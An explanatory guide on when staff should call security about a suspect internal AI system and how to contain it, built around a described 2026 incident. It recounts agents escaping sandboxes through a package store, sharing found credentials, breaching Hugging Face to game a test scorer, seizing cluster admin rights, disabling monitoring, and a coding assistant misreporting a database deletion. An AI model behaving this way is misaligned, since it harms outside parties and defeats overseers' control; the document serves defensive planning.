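# Calling in security teams when an internal AI system may be dangerous, and what containment they can provide

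## What security teams do, and why an AI system is an unusual case for them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence run their models internally for months before releasing them, and never release some of them. An internal AI system is a model, or a set of agents built on one, that runs inside the organisation for research, training, testing or staff use. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to act over many steps. A run is one continuous execution of a model on a task. Containment means limiting what an internal AI system can reach or change while somebody suspects it is dangerous. Security teams do much of this work because they control the networks, accounts, machines and doors.

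The first sign that a security team is needed tends to be small. For example, a researcher reading a test log might see that an agent with no permission to use the internet has fetched a web page. A colleague may have configured the test wrongly, or the agent may have found a way around the barrier that other copies of it are also using. The researcher can mention it informally to a colleague, stop the run or call the security desk, but may have little idea what the security desk would do. A team at OpenAI saw much the same thing in late May 2026, about six weeks before agents from that company broke into another firm's systems.

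### The people at the other end of the call

Information security staff protect computers, networks, accounts and data. Day to day, they issue and withdraw accounts, keep software updated, and decide which of the many alerts from their monitoring tools need attention. Physical security staff protect buildings, machines, cabling and power. They check badges, escort visitors, watch cameras and keep the server rooms locked.

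The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on incident response. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), Revision 3 of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 federal law. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system. A violation of security policy, or an imminent threat of one, also counts. All seven of the guide's examples involve an attacker, but the definition does not require one. An agent that reaches the internet against the rules has violated a security policy, so the researcher has an incident to report whatever the agent was trying to do.

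Responders usually divide their work into six stages:

- Prepare: write the plans, assign the authority and set up the monitoring.
- Detect: notice that something is wrong and verify it.
- Contain: stop the harm from spreading, for example by disconnecting a machine or disabling an account.
- Remove: clear out whatever the attacker left behind, such as extra accounts or hidden programs (NIST's word is "eradication").
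- Recover: bring machines and services back into normal use.
- Learn: find the causes and change the preparations accordingly.

NIST's previous edition, from 2012, showed these stages as a cycle that a separate team completed once per incident. Incidents were rare then, and most were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues spread the work across the whole organisation, under six headings. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The organisation applies lessons to all six as soon as anyone learns them. Nelson and colleagues also dropped the detailed instructions of earlier editions, saying that techniques change too fast for a single document. A laboratory that wants a procedure for containing an AI system will therefore have to write its own.

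Incident handlers verify what happened, collect evidence, limit the damage and look for the cause. The organisation's leaders may need to decide whether to shut down a critical service, and at an AI company a large training run could well be such a service. Physical security staff help when an incident involves a break-in or handlers need to reach a machine in a locked office.

Most of these habits carry over to AI, according to a post by Microsoft's security division. Someone must be in command, and stopping the harm comes before investigating it. An unnecessary alarm does little harm, while a late one can allow a great deal. This is the most direct answer the researcher with the odd log will get from general guidance. The post is mostly about products that produce harmful text, which is a milder problem than an agent with a command line, so the case for calling early is if anything stronger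 for the agent.

### The barriers around a system

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep the code inside it from reaching anything else. The sandboxes in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) are virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a slide deck. Complete isolation is awkward because programming tasks often need software packages from elsewhere. For many tasks, OpenAI withheld direct outbound access, which is the ability to send data beyond a machine or program's own network, and let the sandboxes fetch packages from an internal store instead. The store could reach the internet, which left an indirect path, meaning a route to a forbidden destination through a service the system is allowed to use.

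A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a computer who is making a request. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that many of the sandboxes shared one credential for the package store. This is convenient, but nobody can revoke a shared credential for one agent without revoking it for every agent that uses it.

Two older principles limit how much access a misused credential gives. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that its task requires. Network segmentation means dividing a network into parts and controlling traffic between them, so that control of one machine does not give control of others. OpenAI's report describes both as still vital, and adds that no organisation should assume any single control is fully robust. Least privilege is also easy to neglect. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați.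 Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of Reuters reporting based on unnamed sources, describes a shared code repository at OpenAI in which employees could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored as files. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model somewhere else. Training can also leave behind many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points, so a suspect model may have nearly identical versions in storage or in use. OpenAI found one such checkpoint still running on 29 July 2026, six days after staff had reported that every workload of its model family was shut down.

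### The July 2026 incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models it did not intend to release. Agents built on them began leaving notes for one another in the package store and reaching the internet through it. The store broke down on 4 July. Staff repaired it on 5 and 6 July, but agents soon found other ways through.

From 8 July, agents taking a hacking test with the usual safeguards off were again exchanging messages and using the internet. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used credentials like these and previously unknown software flaws to take over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system.

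On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI, and an alert that day started an investigation. On 20 July OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and began containment. It made its part public on 21 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security matter. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company traces the intrusion to models that used misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. Smaller incidents of this kind may be fairly common. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Its complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, alleges that the company admitted to losing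 control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegation, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

### Intruder, employee, malware

Security teams developed their methods to deal with outside intruders, dishonest employees and malware, which is software written to do harm. An internal AI system has something in common with each.

| | Outside intruder | Dishonest employee | Malware | Internal AI system |
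|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | outside the network | inside | outside, until a file or a person carries it in | inside |
| Credentials | has to steal them | holds them for the job | uses those of the account it infects | holds them for the task, and may find more |
| Numbers | a person or a team | usually one | many identical copies | many copies that can plan and divide work |
| Aim | theft, ransom, damage | gain or grievance | whatever its author built in | usually to finish a task |
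| Can the organisation switch it off? | no | it can suspend the person's access | only machine by machine | yes, in principle |

An internal AI system is already inside the company, whereas an intruder has to work to get in, and it is often in its least restrained form. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models in development may not have completed their safety training. A model gains more access once staff start using it for their own work. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI policy statement of November 2026, relies mainly on sandboxes during research and on close monitoring during internal use. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the statement, employees can give a model access during internal use to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure.

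An AI system can cause trouble using only the access it was legitimately given. OpenAI's agents built their message board in May with a credential that OpenAI had given them, and they exploited no flaw. Monitoring for stolen passwords would have found nothing wrong. A dishonest employee also has legitimate access, and is probably the most useful comparison for thinking about access. The comparison works less well for physical measures. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who, Mediafax reports, is accused of planting an audio recorder in a conference room for executives. Someone has to carry a recorder into a room past badge readers and cameras, whereas an AI system can act without physically entering a room.

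Unlike an employee, an AI system can run as thousands of agents at once. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers a set of tests in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are estimates, because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from its data. Even if the true numbers were half as large, a responder who stopped one agent would have achieved very little, because the others could still read what it had posted.

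The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better test result. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face to look for solutions. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since they already had a way to generate the answers. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but it went ahead.

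The agents' lack of malice is little comfort to the firm whose servers they took over. An employer also can't deter an agent with the threat of dismissal or prosecution. But knowing an agent's task helps responders guess where it will go next, because an agent pursuing a score goes wherever it expects to find the answers.

With malware, an analyst can take a sample, run it again and see what it does. Microsoft points out that a model may respond differently when given the same input again, and that its behaviour comes from training and context, so there is no single faulty line of code to patch. Responders therefore cannot count on reproducing the event, and one clean test afterwards is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

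Despite all this, the organisation has one large advantage, which is that it controls the hardware the AI system runs on. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a tool called Control Room. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), it cuts off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and refuses every request if the tool itself breaks down. Defenders have nothing like this against an intruder. But stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. In July agents had installed a remote-control program on Hugging Face's servers, and stopping the model would not have removed it. On 19 July agents built on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used it to regain administrator access there.

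### Three separate dangers

A suspect system may act on outside targets, or it may damage or take over the organisation's own machines. It may also send its weights outside the organisation, or a person may take them. Responders need to know which of these they are facing, because a measure that deals with one can do nothing about the others.

When an AI system harms outside targets, the security team needs to cut the system's outbound access and withdraw its credentials, then find out whom it reached. The organisation cannot complete the response alone. OpenAI could stop its agents, but only Hugging Face could clean its own servers and replace the credentials that the agents had taken from them.

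On the organisation's own machines, the system could gain control of the tools responders would use to contain it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents, which had administrator rights over the research cluster, obtained access tokens for the service that stores the company's cloud secrets and opened connections that may have exposed a limited part of its internal systems to the internet. Responders then have to isolate and rebuild the machines because they can no longer trust data from them. OpenAI states that this activity played no part in the events that led to Hugging Face, so closing off the agents' route there would not necessarily have protected the cluster.

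Loss of the weights is the hardest of the three to undo, because the original owner can't shut down a copy running on somebody else's hardware. Security teams guard against it by restricting storage, keeping few copies, limiting how much data can leave the network, and controlling who can leave with a drive. OpenAI reports that its agents gained administrator rights, tokens and keys on its own machines, and does not list weights among the gains. Staff still locked down the weights by moving the suspect model family's checkpoints into restricted storage, deleting the copies in the research areas and starting to change the encryption keys.

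## What to settle before an emergency

Security staff can contain an internal AI system quickly only if the organisation has already decided who may stop it, listed where it runs and built a tool that stops it. OpenAI's readiness was tested in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, when a research model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitoring software flagged the incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. In NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI admits that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Somebody shut it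 down manually about two and a half hours later.

Faster detection would have saved a few minutes at most. The rest of the delay seems to have come from a failed stopping mechanism and doubt about what to do next, both of which an organisation can deal with in advance.

### Who may stop what

Some containment decisions are much more disruptive than others. Ending one run wastes some computing time, while pausing training can delay a product by weeks. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the largest planned run stayed on hold after that, and the new security standards caused significant costs and delays. A night-shift engineer who thinks a decision might be that disruptive, and has no explicit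 permission to make it, will probably wait until morning.

It therefore makes sense to let junior staff make decisions on their own when a mistake would do little harm. One possible division of decisions is below. The incident commander is the person in charge of the response.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Who can order it alone, at any hour | Who hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one run | hours of computing | any responder on call | the run's owner |
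| Stop a model everywhere | a day or so of its users' work | the incident commander on call | heads of research |
| Cut a cluster's outbound access | the work of everyone on that cluster | the incident commander on call | heads of research and infrastructure |
| Pause training of a model family | weeks of delay | one named executive, or a named deputy | the board |

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, gives a sample division of responsibilities. When a model has to go offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision and an AI engineer carries it out. The commander consults the legal team and informs the communications staff. Waiting for a lawyer who is asleep could delay the shutdown, so the plan should state that responders may stop the model first and consult afterwards.

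The consent of the person using the model might also matter. OpenAI has described a monitor for long working sessions that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. Letting the user decide is reasonable for everyday alarms, since the user knows the task best. But the user also wants the task finished, so in a serious case someone with no stake in the task should decide whether to resume.

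In its August 2026 report on the July incident, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" for cases of misaligned behaviour, including who can pause or end the activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It also promised to specify which teams must take part in a response, including security and safety staff, and to define the levels of severity that require escalation. Nearly all of this was still to be done, and the plan does not name who will hold each right. Responders already had the right to end the experiment when the monitoring system paged them, at any hour, about the most severe alerts. OpenAI was also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. The promises had evidently not yet settled the matter in practice when the confusion in September arose a few weeks later.

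OpenAI's November statement on managing frontier risk describes more measures that are in force. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves to outside customers. It may review these decisions with its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, and a board committee may oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. This is a sensible way to decide on a release over several weeks, but it won't work when someone must decide in the middle of the night whether to end a run.

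The statement also contains a rule better suited to emergencies. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Because the company made this decision beforehand, nobody has to find the right person to ask. The rule would have covered the September case, provided the automatic stop worked. Organisations would do well to agree on a short list of events that stop work, and to require someone other than the run's owner to approve any resumption.

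### A list of copies, credentials and services

Authority to stop a model is of little use if nobody knows where it is. An inventory should record every place where the model runs, every stored checkpoint, every credential its agents hold and every service they can reach.

Suppose a laboratory becomes suspicious of a model called Heron. The inventory shows it running in a training cluster, a test cluster and a coding tool for staff, each with its own credential for a shared package store. Security staff stop all three and revoke their credentials within 20 minutes. The dashboard shows nothing running, and most of the team goes home.

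In March, however, a researcher had set up a nightly job that cleans data with an older Heron checkpoint, and forgotten to list it. The job starts at 2 a.m. with a fourth credential, which still gives access to the package store. Its agent looks there for a missing file, finds notes and working keys that the stopped agents left, and continues their work. The responders did everything on their list correctly, so they have no reason to look for a problem until morning.

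The example is invented, but its parts resemble events at OpenAI in July, when staff found a running checkpoint days late and a different model picked up key material left by earlier agents. Inventories should therefore also show which models descend from which. OpenAI stopped all work on the main research model on 25 July and also stopped the models derived from it.

The list of services is probably the easiest part to get wrong, because it has to include services that seem harmless. In May, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package store and through a cache of web pages that some tasks had permission to use. Staff who knew only about the package store would have left the second route open. In July, OpenAI's agents also kept data and credentials in an account on another company's platform, using login details they had found exposed on the internet. OpenAI had never issued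 that login, so a list of its own credentials would not have included it.

Agents can also create accounts and other resources that belong in the inventory. During the first hours of 20 July, responders at OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the package store that agents had used for messages. No list drawn up beforehand could have included these, so someone has to compare the inventory regularly with what the machines and account systems show, and treat any unlisted item as suspicious. OpenAI has begun to do part of this. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the company continuously checks for models running outside Control Room, its system for authorising and stopping research jobs.

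A shorter inventory is easier to keep accurate. Help Net Security reports that in August OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time rather than only when a task needs them. OpenAI had also suspended research work in which models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then assessed individual jobs before letting them resume, in effect compiling part of an inventory after the emergency. A significant number of jobs were still paused in mid-August.

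### A way to stop runs

Responders need to be able to stop runs by task, by model and by type of agent, because they may not know at first which of these is at fault. If a test encourages dangerous behaviour, they should stop it for every model, but if the model is the problem, it will still be running elsewhere. OpenAI had this problem in July. It blocked the hacking test entirely on 20 July, but staff did not report until 23 July that every job using the suspect model family had been shut down. The August report describes a tool that OpenAI was still developing to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task.

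Control Room stops a job by withdrawing its permission to use a model. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it. The job sends this number with each request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone cancels the number, the engine refuses further requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the engines store recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests.

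Raj reports that OpenAI put the check in the engine rather than in each job's code because many teams write research code and change it often, whereas the engines share a small number of standard code paths. A check in the engine also works when a job ignores an instruction to stop, because the job gets no more output from the model.

The tool has limits, which CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* sets out well:

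- The job's own process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A script that an agent has already started could presumably go on copying or deleting files.
- The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. In September most of the time passed before anyone stopped the run, and a faster switch alone would not have told staff whether to use it.
- OpenAI has released no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the tool or how many stops were false alarms.

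Control Room also stops jobs, and one model may be working in hundreds of them. To stop the model everywhere, a responder would presumably need each job's number, which again requires a good inventory.

A stopping tool must not depend on systems that the model can alter. If an automatic stop relies on a monitor, an agent that disables the monitor also disables the stop. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general noted in his complaint that OpenAI itself had reported discovering in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

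Administrator rights cause a similar problem. If the only way to stop the agents that took over the research cluster on 19 July had been a command to that cluster, they could have cancelled the command or restarted the run. Control Room helps here because it refuses all requests when it breaks down, so an agent that disabled it would lose access to the model. The Insider reports that in November this protection covered research on the most advanced models and was due to cover the remaining research within days.

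One way to check for such dependence is to list what each credential in the inventory could change. None should allow changes to the stopping tool, the monitor that triggers it, the system that pages the responders, the response plan or the responders' messages. A model with access to the company's Slack could also read a discussion about shutting it down, so the response group needs a separate channel.

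OpenAI could record all this in the approved safety case it now requires for every research job that involves agents. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power is hard. But even a modest document could name the person who may stop the run and give the date someone last tested the stop.

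### The response group and the line to it

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking test and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Their mistake is understandable, because the test was meant to elicit hacking. Someone who studied the model's behaviour might have been more worried that agents in separate tests were writing to one another.

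Another team had known about the message board since late May, but OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize that the board existed or why it mattered.

OpenAI concluded that such incidents can require staff from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the team that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training). The Coalition for Secure AI would include AI engineers, data scientists, security analysts, lawyers, communications specialists and representatives of the business. All of these people will be useful at some point, but such a large group is slow to assemble. Four roles are probably enough for the first hour: a security responder, an engineer who can operate the stopping tool, someone who knows how the model behaves, and a person with authority to decide. Each needs a substitute, because a response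 can last for days. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends scheduled rotation, mainly to protect staff from prolonged exposure to harmful content, though exhaustion seems the more likely problem in incidents involving agents.

The group also depends on other employees to report what they see. OpenAI introduced an internal reporting process in September 2026, after criticism of its silence about an earlier episode. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident.

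*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's new process, any employee may flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases take longer. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

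This process decides what the company publishes, and six business days is far too long to wait when a run is in progress. But its two best features would also work in emergencies. Any employee should be able to call the responder on duty without asking a manager first. If the manager or the responder refuses to act, the employee should have the number of a second person, outside the team that owns the run, who can order a stop. Employees have to be able to bypass security staff as well as research managers, since the response staff advised against stopping in June. They also have to believe that a false alarm will not count against them, which Microsoft calls psychologically safe escalation.

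### Drills

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tabletop exercises every quarter, in which staff talk through an imagined incident, along with hands-on drills that test containment and measure response times. Microsoft asks for at least one exercise a year on an AI-specific scenario. One a year seems too few for a laboratory whose models and tools change every few months. Some faults can be found only by stopping a real run. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed the fault that appeared in September, because everyone at the table would have assumed that the run would stop automatically.

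A drill should time each step separately:

- **Forbidden action to alert.** This took up to 15 minutes in September. When OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new monitoring in place, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today. That was more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face.
- **Alert to a person reading it.** The September figure was three minutes. It is worth repeating this at night and on a public holiday.
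- **Reading to an order to stop.** An ambiguous case is best here, with the run's owner arguing that it should continue.
- **Order to the last model output.** OpenAI claims a maximum of 35 seconds.
- **Order to confirmation that every copy has stopped and every credential has ceased to work.** This is likely to take longest, and in July it took days.

Microsoft aims for staff to be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. If the 60 minutes are counted from when the reviewer acknowledged the alert, the September response missed that target by a wide margin.

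Organisers can make a drill harder by telling the incident commander not to answer the phone, or by hiding an unlisted copy of a harmless model to see whether anyone finds it. They could also attack the tool used to stop runs. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape their sandboxes, and it could have them try to keep a run going after an order to end it.

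### Where the two guides fall short

Neither guide prepares responders very well for a system that resists containment. The Coalition's framework is more detailed and covers roles and exercises well, but most of its incident types involve a person attacking an AI system, for example by poisoning its training data or stealing the model. Its example of the type called "Rogue Agentic AI" is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says thanks. The recommended containment for agents is to disable their tools and tighten their permissions. This is sound, but the framework's containment table does not address whether an agent might interfere with these steps. The planning checklist also includes an inventory of production models, which would have missed the research prototype behind most of the July activity.

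Some of the Coalition's advice could make matters worse. It recommends taking forensic copies, including of the model weights, before containment. That is sensible when the evidence might vanish and the attacker has left. If an agent is still active, copying first gives it more time to act, and every copy of the weights is another checkpoint to guard. The Coalition also suggests switching to an earlier "safe" version of the model, but that version may well have the same fault.

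Microsoft's guide avoids the first mistake by putting containment before investigation. Its measures for the first hour are blocking known bad inputs, turning on content filters and restricting access. These are designed for harmful text, and the first two would do little against an agent that already has its instructions and is working through a command line. Microsoft asks for clear ownership of each stage but doesn't say who decides to shut a model down. It also doesn't call for an inventory of copies and credentials, or for checking whether the model could tamper with the controls. A team could therefore meet all of Microsoft's success criteria with a stopping tool that its own agents could switch off.

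## When to call security and when to stop the system

Calling the security team and stopping the system should be separate decisions, and calling should require far less evidence. A call takes a few people an hour or two, while a stop may waste days of computing and delay everyone who depends on the results. If staff treat them as one decision, someone who isn't sure enough to stop a run probably won't report their concern either.

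Confusing calling security with stopping the system can also cause trouble after the call. OpenAI's responders let the hacking test continue on 27 June, and the company's technical report mentions no other restriction on those agents until the package store broke down a week later. Responders who let a run continue can still withdraw a credential, cut the run's outbound access or assign someone to watch it.

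### Signals that should prompt a call

Staff recognise a warning more easily if they have written down in advance what they are looking for. Military analysts did this during the Cold War, when they listed the preparations an enemy would make before an attack and then watched for them. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has applied the method to AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, distinguish an indicator, which is a behaviour that would be a warning if it occurred, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

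- Scheming: secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to obey. Missing or inconsistent records of the model's reasoning can be a sign.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users, or influencing people and other AI systems to gain access.
- Deception: creating false beliefs, for example by behaving differently in tests and in real use.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement, including by hiding errors.
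- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond what the system may have.
- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that training taught by mistake. A chatbot trained on satisfaction scores might learn to agree with everyone.
- Drift: a gradual decline in truthfulness or in compliance with safety rules.

Several of these are hard to establish without an expert who studies models. Unauthorised resource acquisition is the most useful for a security team because it leaves traces in ordinary equipment, such as unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permissions. A researcher doesn't need to determine whether a model is scheming before calling security. The five signals below are easier to observe, and all of them appeared at OpenAI in 2026.

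| Signal | Example at OpenAI | Harmless explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Probing of boundaries | Agents scanned the internal research network during a hacking test | The task calls for scanning, and the scan stayed inside the test |
| Unexpected internet access | Agents in training reached outside sites through the package store | Someone gave this task web access |
| Credentials the system was not given | An agent searched for a file with a stranger's login token that it had found online | The token is part of the test |
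| Messages between runs that should be separate | An agent left a note in the package store asking for a missing file | A developer switched on a tool for cooperation |
| Tampering with logs | Models tried to erase or alter records of their own actions | A routine job deleted temporary files |

Any one of these justifies a call to security, and so does a failed attempt at one. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not reach the files it needed, and tried to get to the internet through the package store. It failed, but other agents had succeeded by 26 May. OpenAI now plans to include among its triggers for escalation attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of another company's security.

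Sometimes a trend is more worrying than any single event. One agent in training had to set the time shown on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent took administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a reward. This incident might reasonably have seemed minor on its own, but OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main July model.

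Responders should stop a system sooner for tampering with logs than for most other signals, because they need the logs to judge everything else. OpenAI reports that models sometimes tried to alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw, and it found little evidence that the models were trying to fool human reviewers. This reflects well on the logging, but I would not want a responder to rely on it during an emergency.

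Responders also shouldn't accept the system's own explanation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operator that the deletion was irreversible, which delayed the recovery. Whether or not the assistant meant to deceive, the operator would have done better to check a record that the assistant could not edit.

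The think tank also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests, level 2 covers isolated cases in real use, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern across deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. These levels describe the field as a whole and are a poor guide to one run. For example, the July incident began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it damaged another company's systems, which suggests level 4. Counting indicators is still useful for a single run. Three different signals are usually more worrying than three repeats of the same signal, because a single misconfiguration is less likely to explain them all.

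### Putting numbers on the two thresholds

A simple rule compares the harm that acting would prevent, on average, with the cost of acting:

act when p × e × L > C

Acting is worthwhile when p is greater than C / (e × L). Here p is the chance that the danger is real, L is the loss if nobody acts, e is the share of that loss that acting would prevent, and C is the loss that acting would itself cause.

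The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a dangerous run would cause a $20 million loss and acting would prevent half of it, so e × L is $10 million. Calling security costs $2,000 in staff time, stopping the system costs $200,000 in lost work, and a pause that staff can quickly reverse might cost $20,000.

| Action | Cost | Act if the chance of real danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Call security | $2,000 | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
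| Pause the run | $20,000 | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| Stop the run | $200,000 | 2% (1 in 50) |

Calling security is worthwhile even if thousands of calls are false alarms for each one that matters. Most people's instinct is to wait until they are fairly confident, which on these figures is much too late. The table also shows why a reversible pause that causes little disruption is so valuable. If a measure is a tenth as disruptive, staff can justify using it when danger is a tenth as likely.

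Using the same e for a call and a stop overstates the value of a call, because a call prevents harm only if someone acts on it. If calls prevented just 5 per cent of the harm, the threshold for calling would rise to 0.2 per cent, which is still a tenth of the threshold for stopping. If responders never act on calls, e is zero and no call is worth making.

### How often an alert is right

To estimate p, responders need to know how often the monitor is right and how common dangerous runs are (the base rate). Suppose an organisation has 10,000 runs a day, one of which is dangerous. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. The monitor would raise about 100 false alerts a day, so only about 1 in 100 of its alerts would be correct.

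The monitor flags the dangerous run 95 times in 100, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,999 harmless runs every day, so only about 0.9 per cent of its alerts are correct. On these figures, an alert justifies calling security but not fully stopping the system.

Now add a second, independent check, which catches 90 per cent of the dangerous runs it sees and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It removes most of the false alarms:

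| | Dangerous runs per day | Harmless runs per day | Chance that a flagged run is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1 | 9,999 | n/a |
| Flagged by the monitor | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both | 0.86 | 5 | 15% |

A 15 per cent chance that the alarm is real easily justifies a stop, even though about six in seven such alarms are false. Stopping every run the monitor flags would cost about $20 million a day and prevent an average loss of $9.5 million. Stopping only the runs that both checks flag would cost about $1.2 million and prevent an average loss of $8.6 million.

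If the second check clears a run that the monitor flagged, the chance of danger falls to about 0.1 per cent. That is still five times the threshold for a call, so someone should look at cleared alerts from time to time. But responders can't take a hundred calls a day seriously for long, and the $2,000 price only holds while they have attention to spare. Most organisations will need to automate some of the early checking.

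OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, followed by a human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity and is designed to allow false alarms. A second model, the reviewer, then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer flags something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the longer history and the purpose of the test. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the first layer did not flag, which helps catch what that layer missed. The most sensitive work, including reinforcement learning on frontier models, goes straight to the reviewer.

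The 15 per cent figure depends on the two checks making mistakes independently. If both read the same transcript, an odd but harmless phrase may mislead both, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Still, a stop would be justified in the example even if the second check wrongly passed on about 42 per cent of the monitor's false alarms. For sensitive work, OpenAI also compares the transcript with network logs. This is probably the most useful kind of second check, because the two records come from different sources.

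### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous runs. If it were one in 1,000, about 9 per cent of the runs the monitor flagged would be dangerous, enough to justify stopping on its alert alone. If it were one in 100,000, only 1.7 per cent of the runs that both checks flagged would be dangerous, too few to justify stopping under the rule. A tenfold error in either direction would change the decision, and I doubt any laboratory can estimate the base rate more accurately than that.

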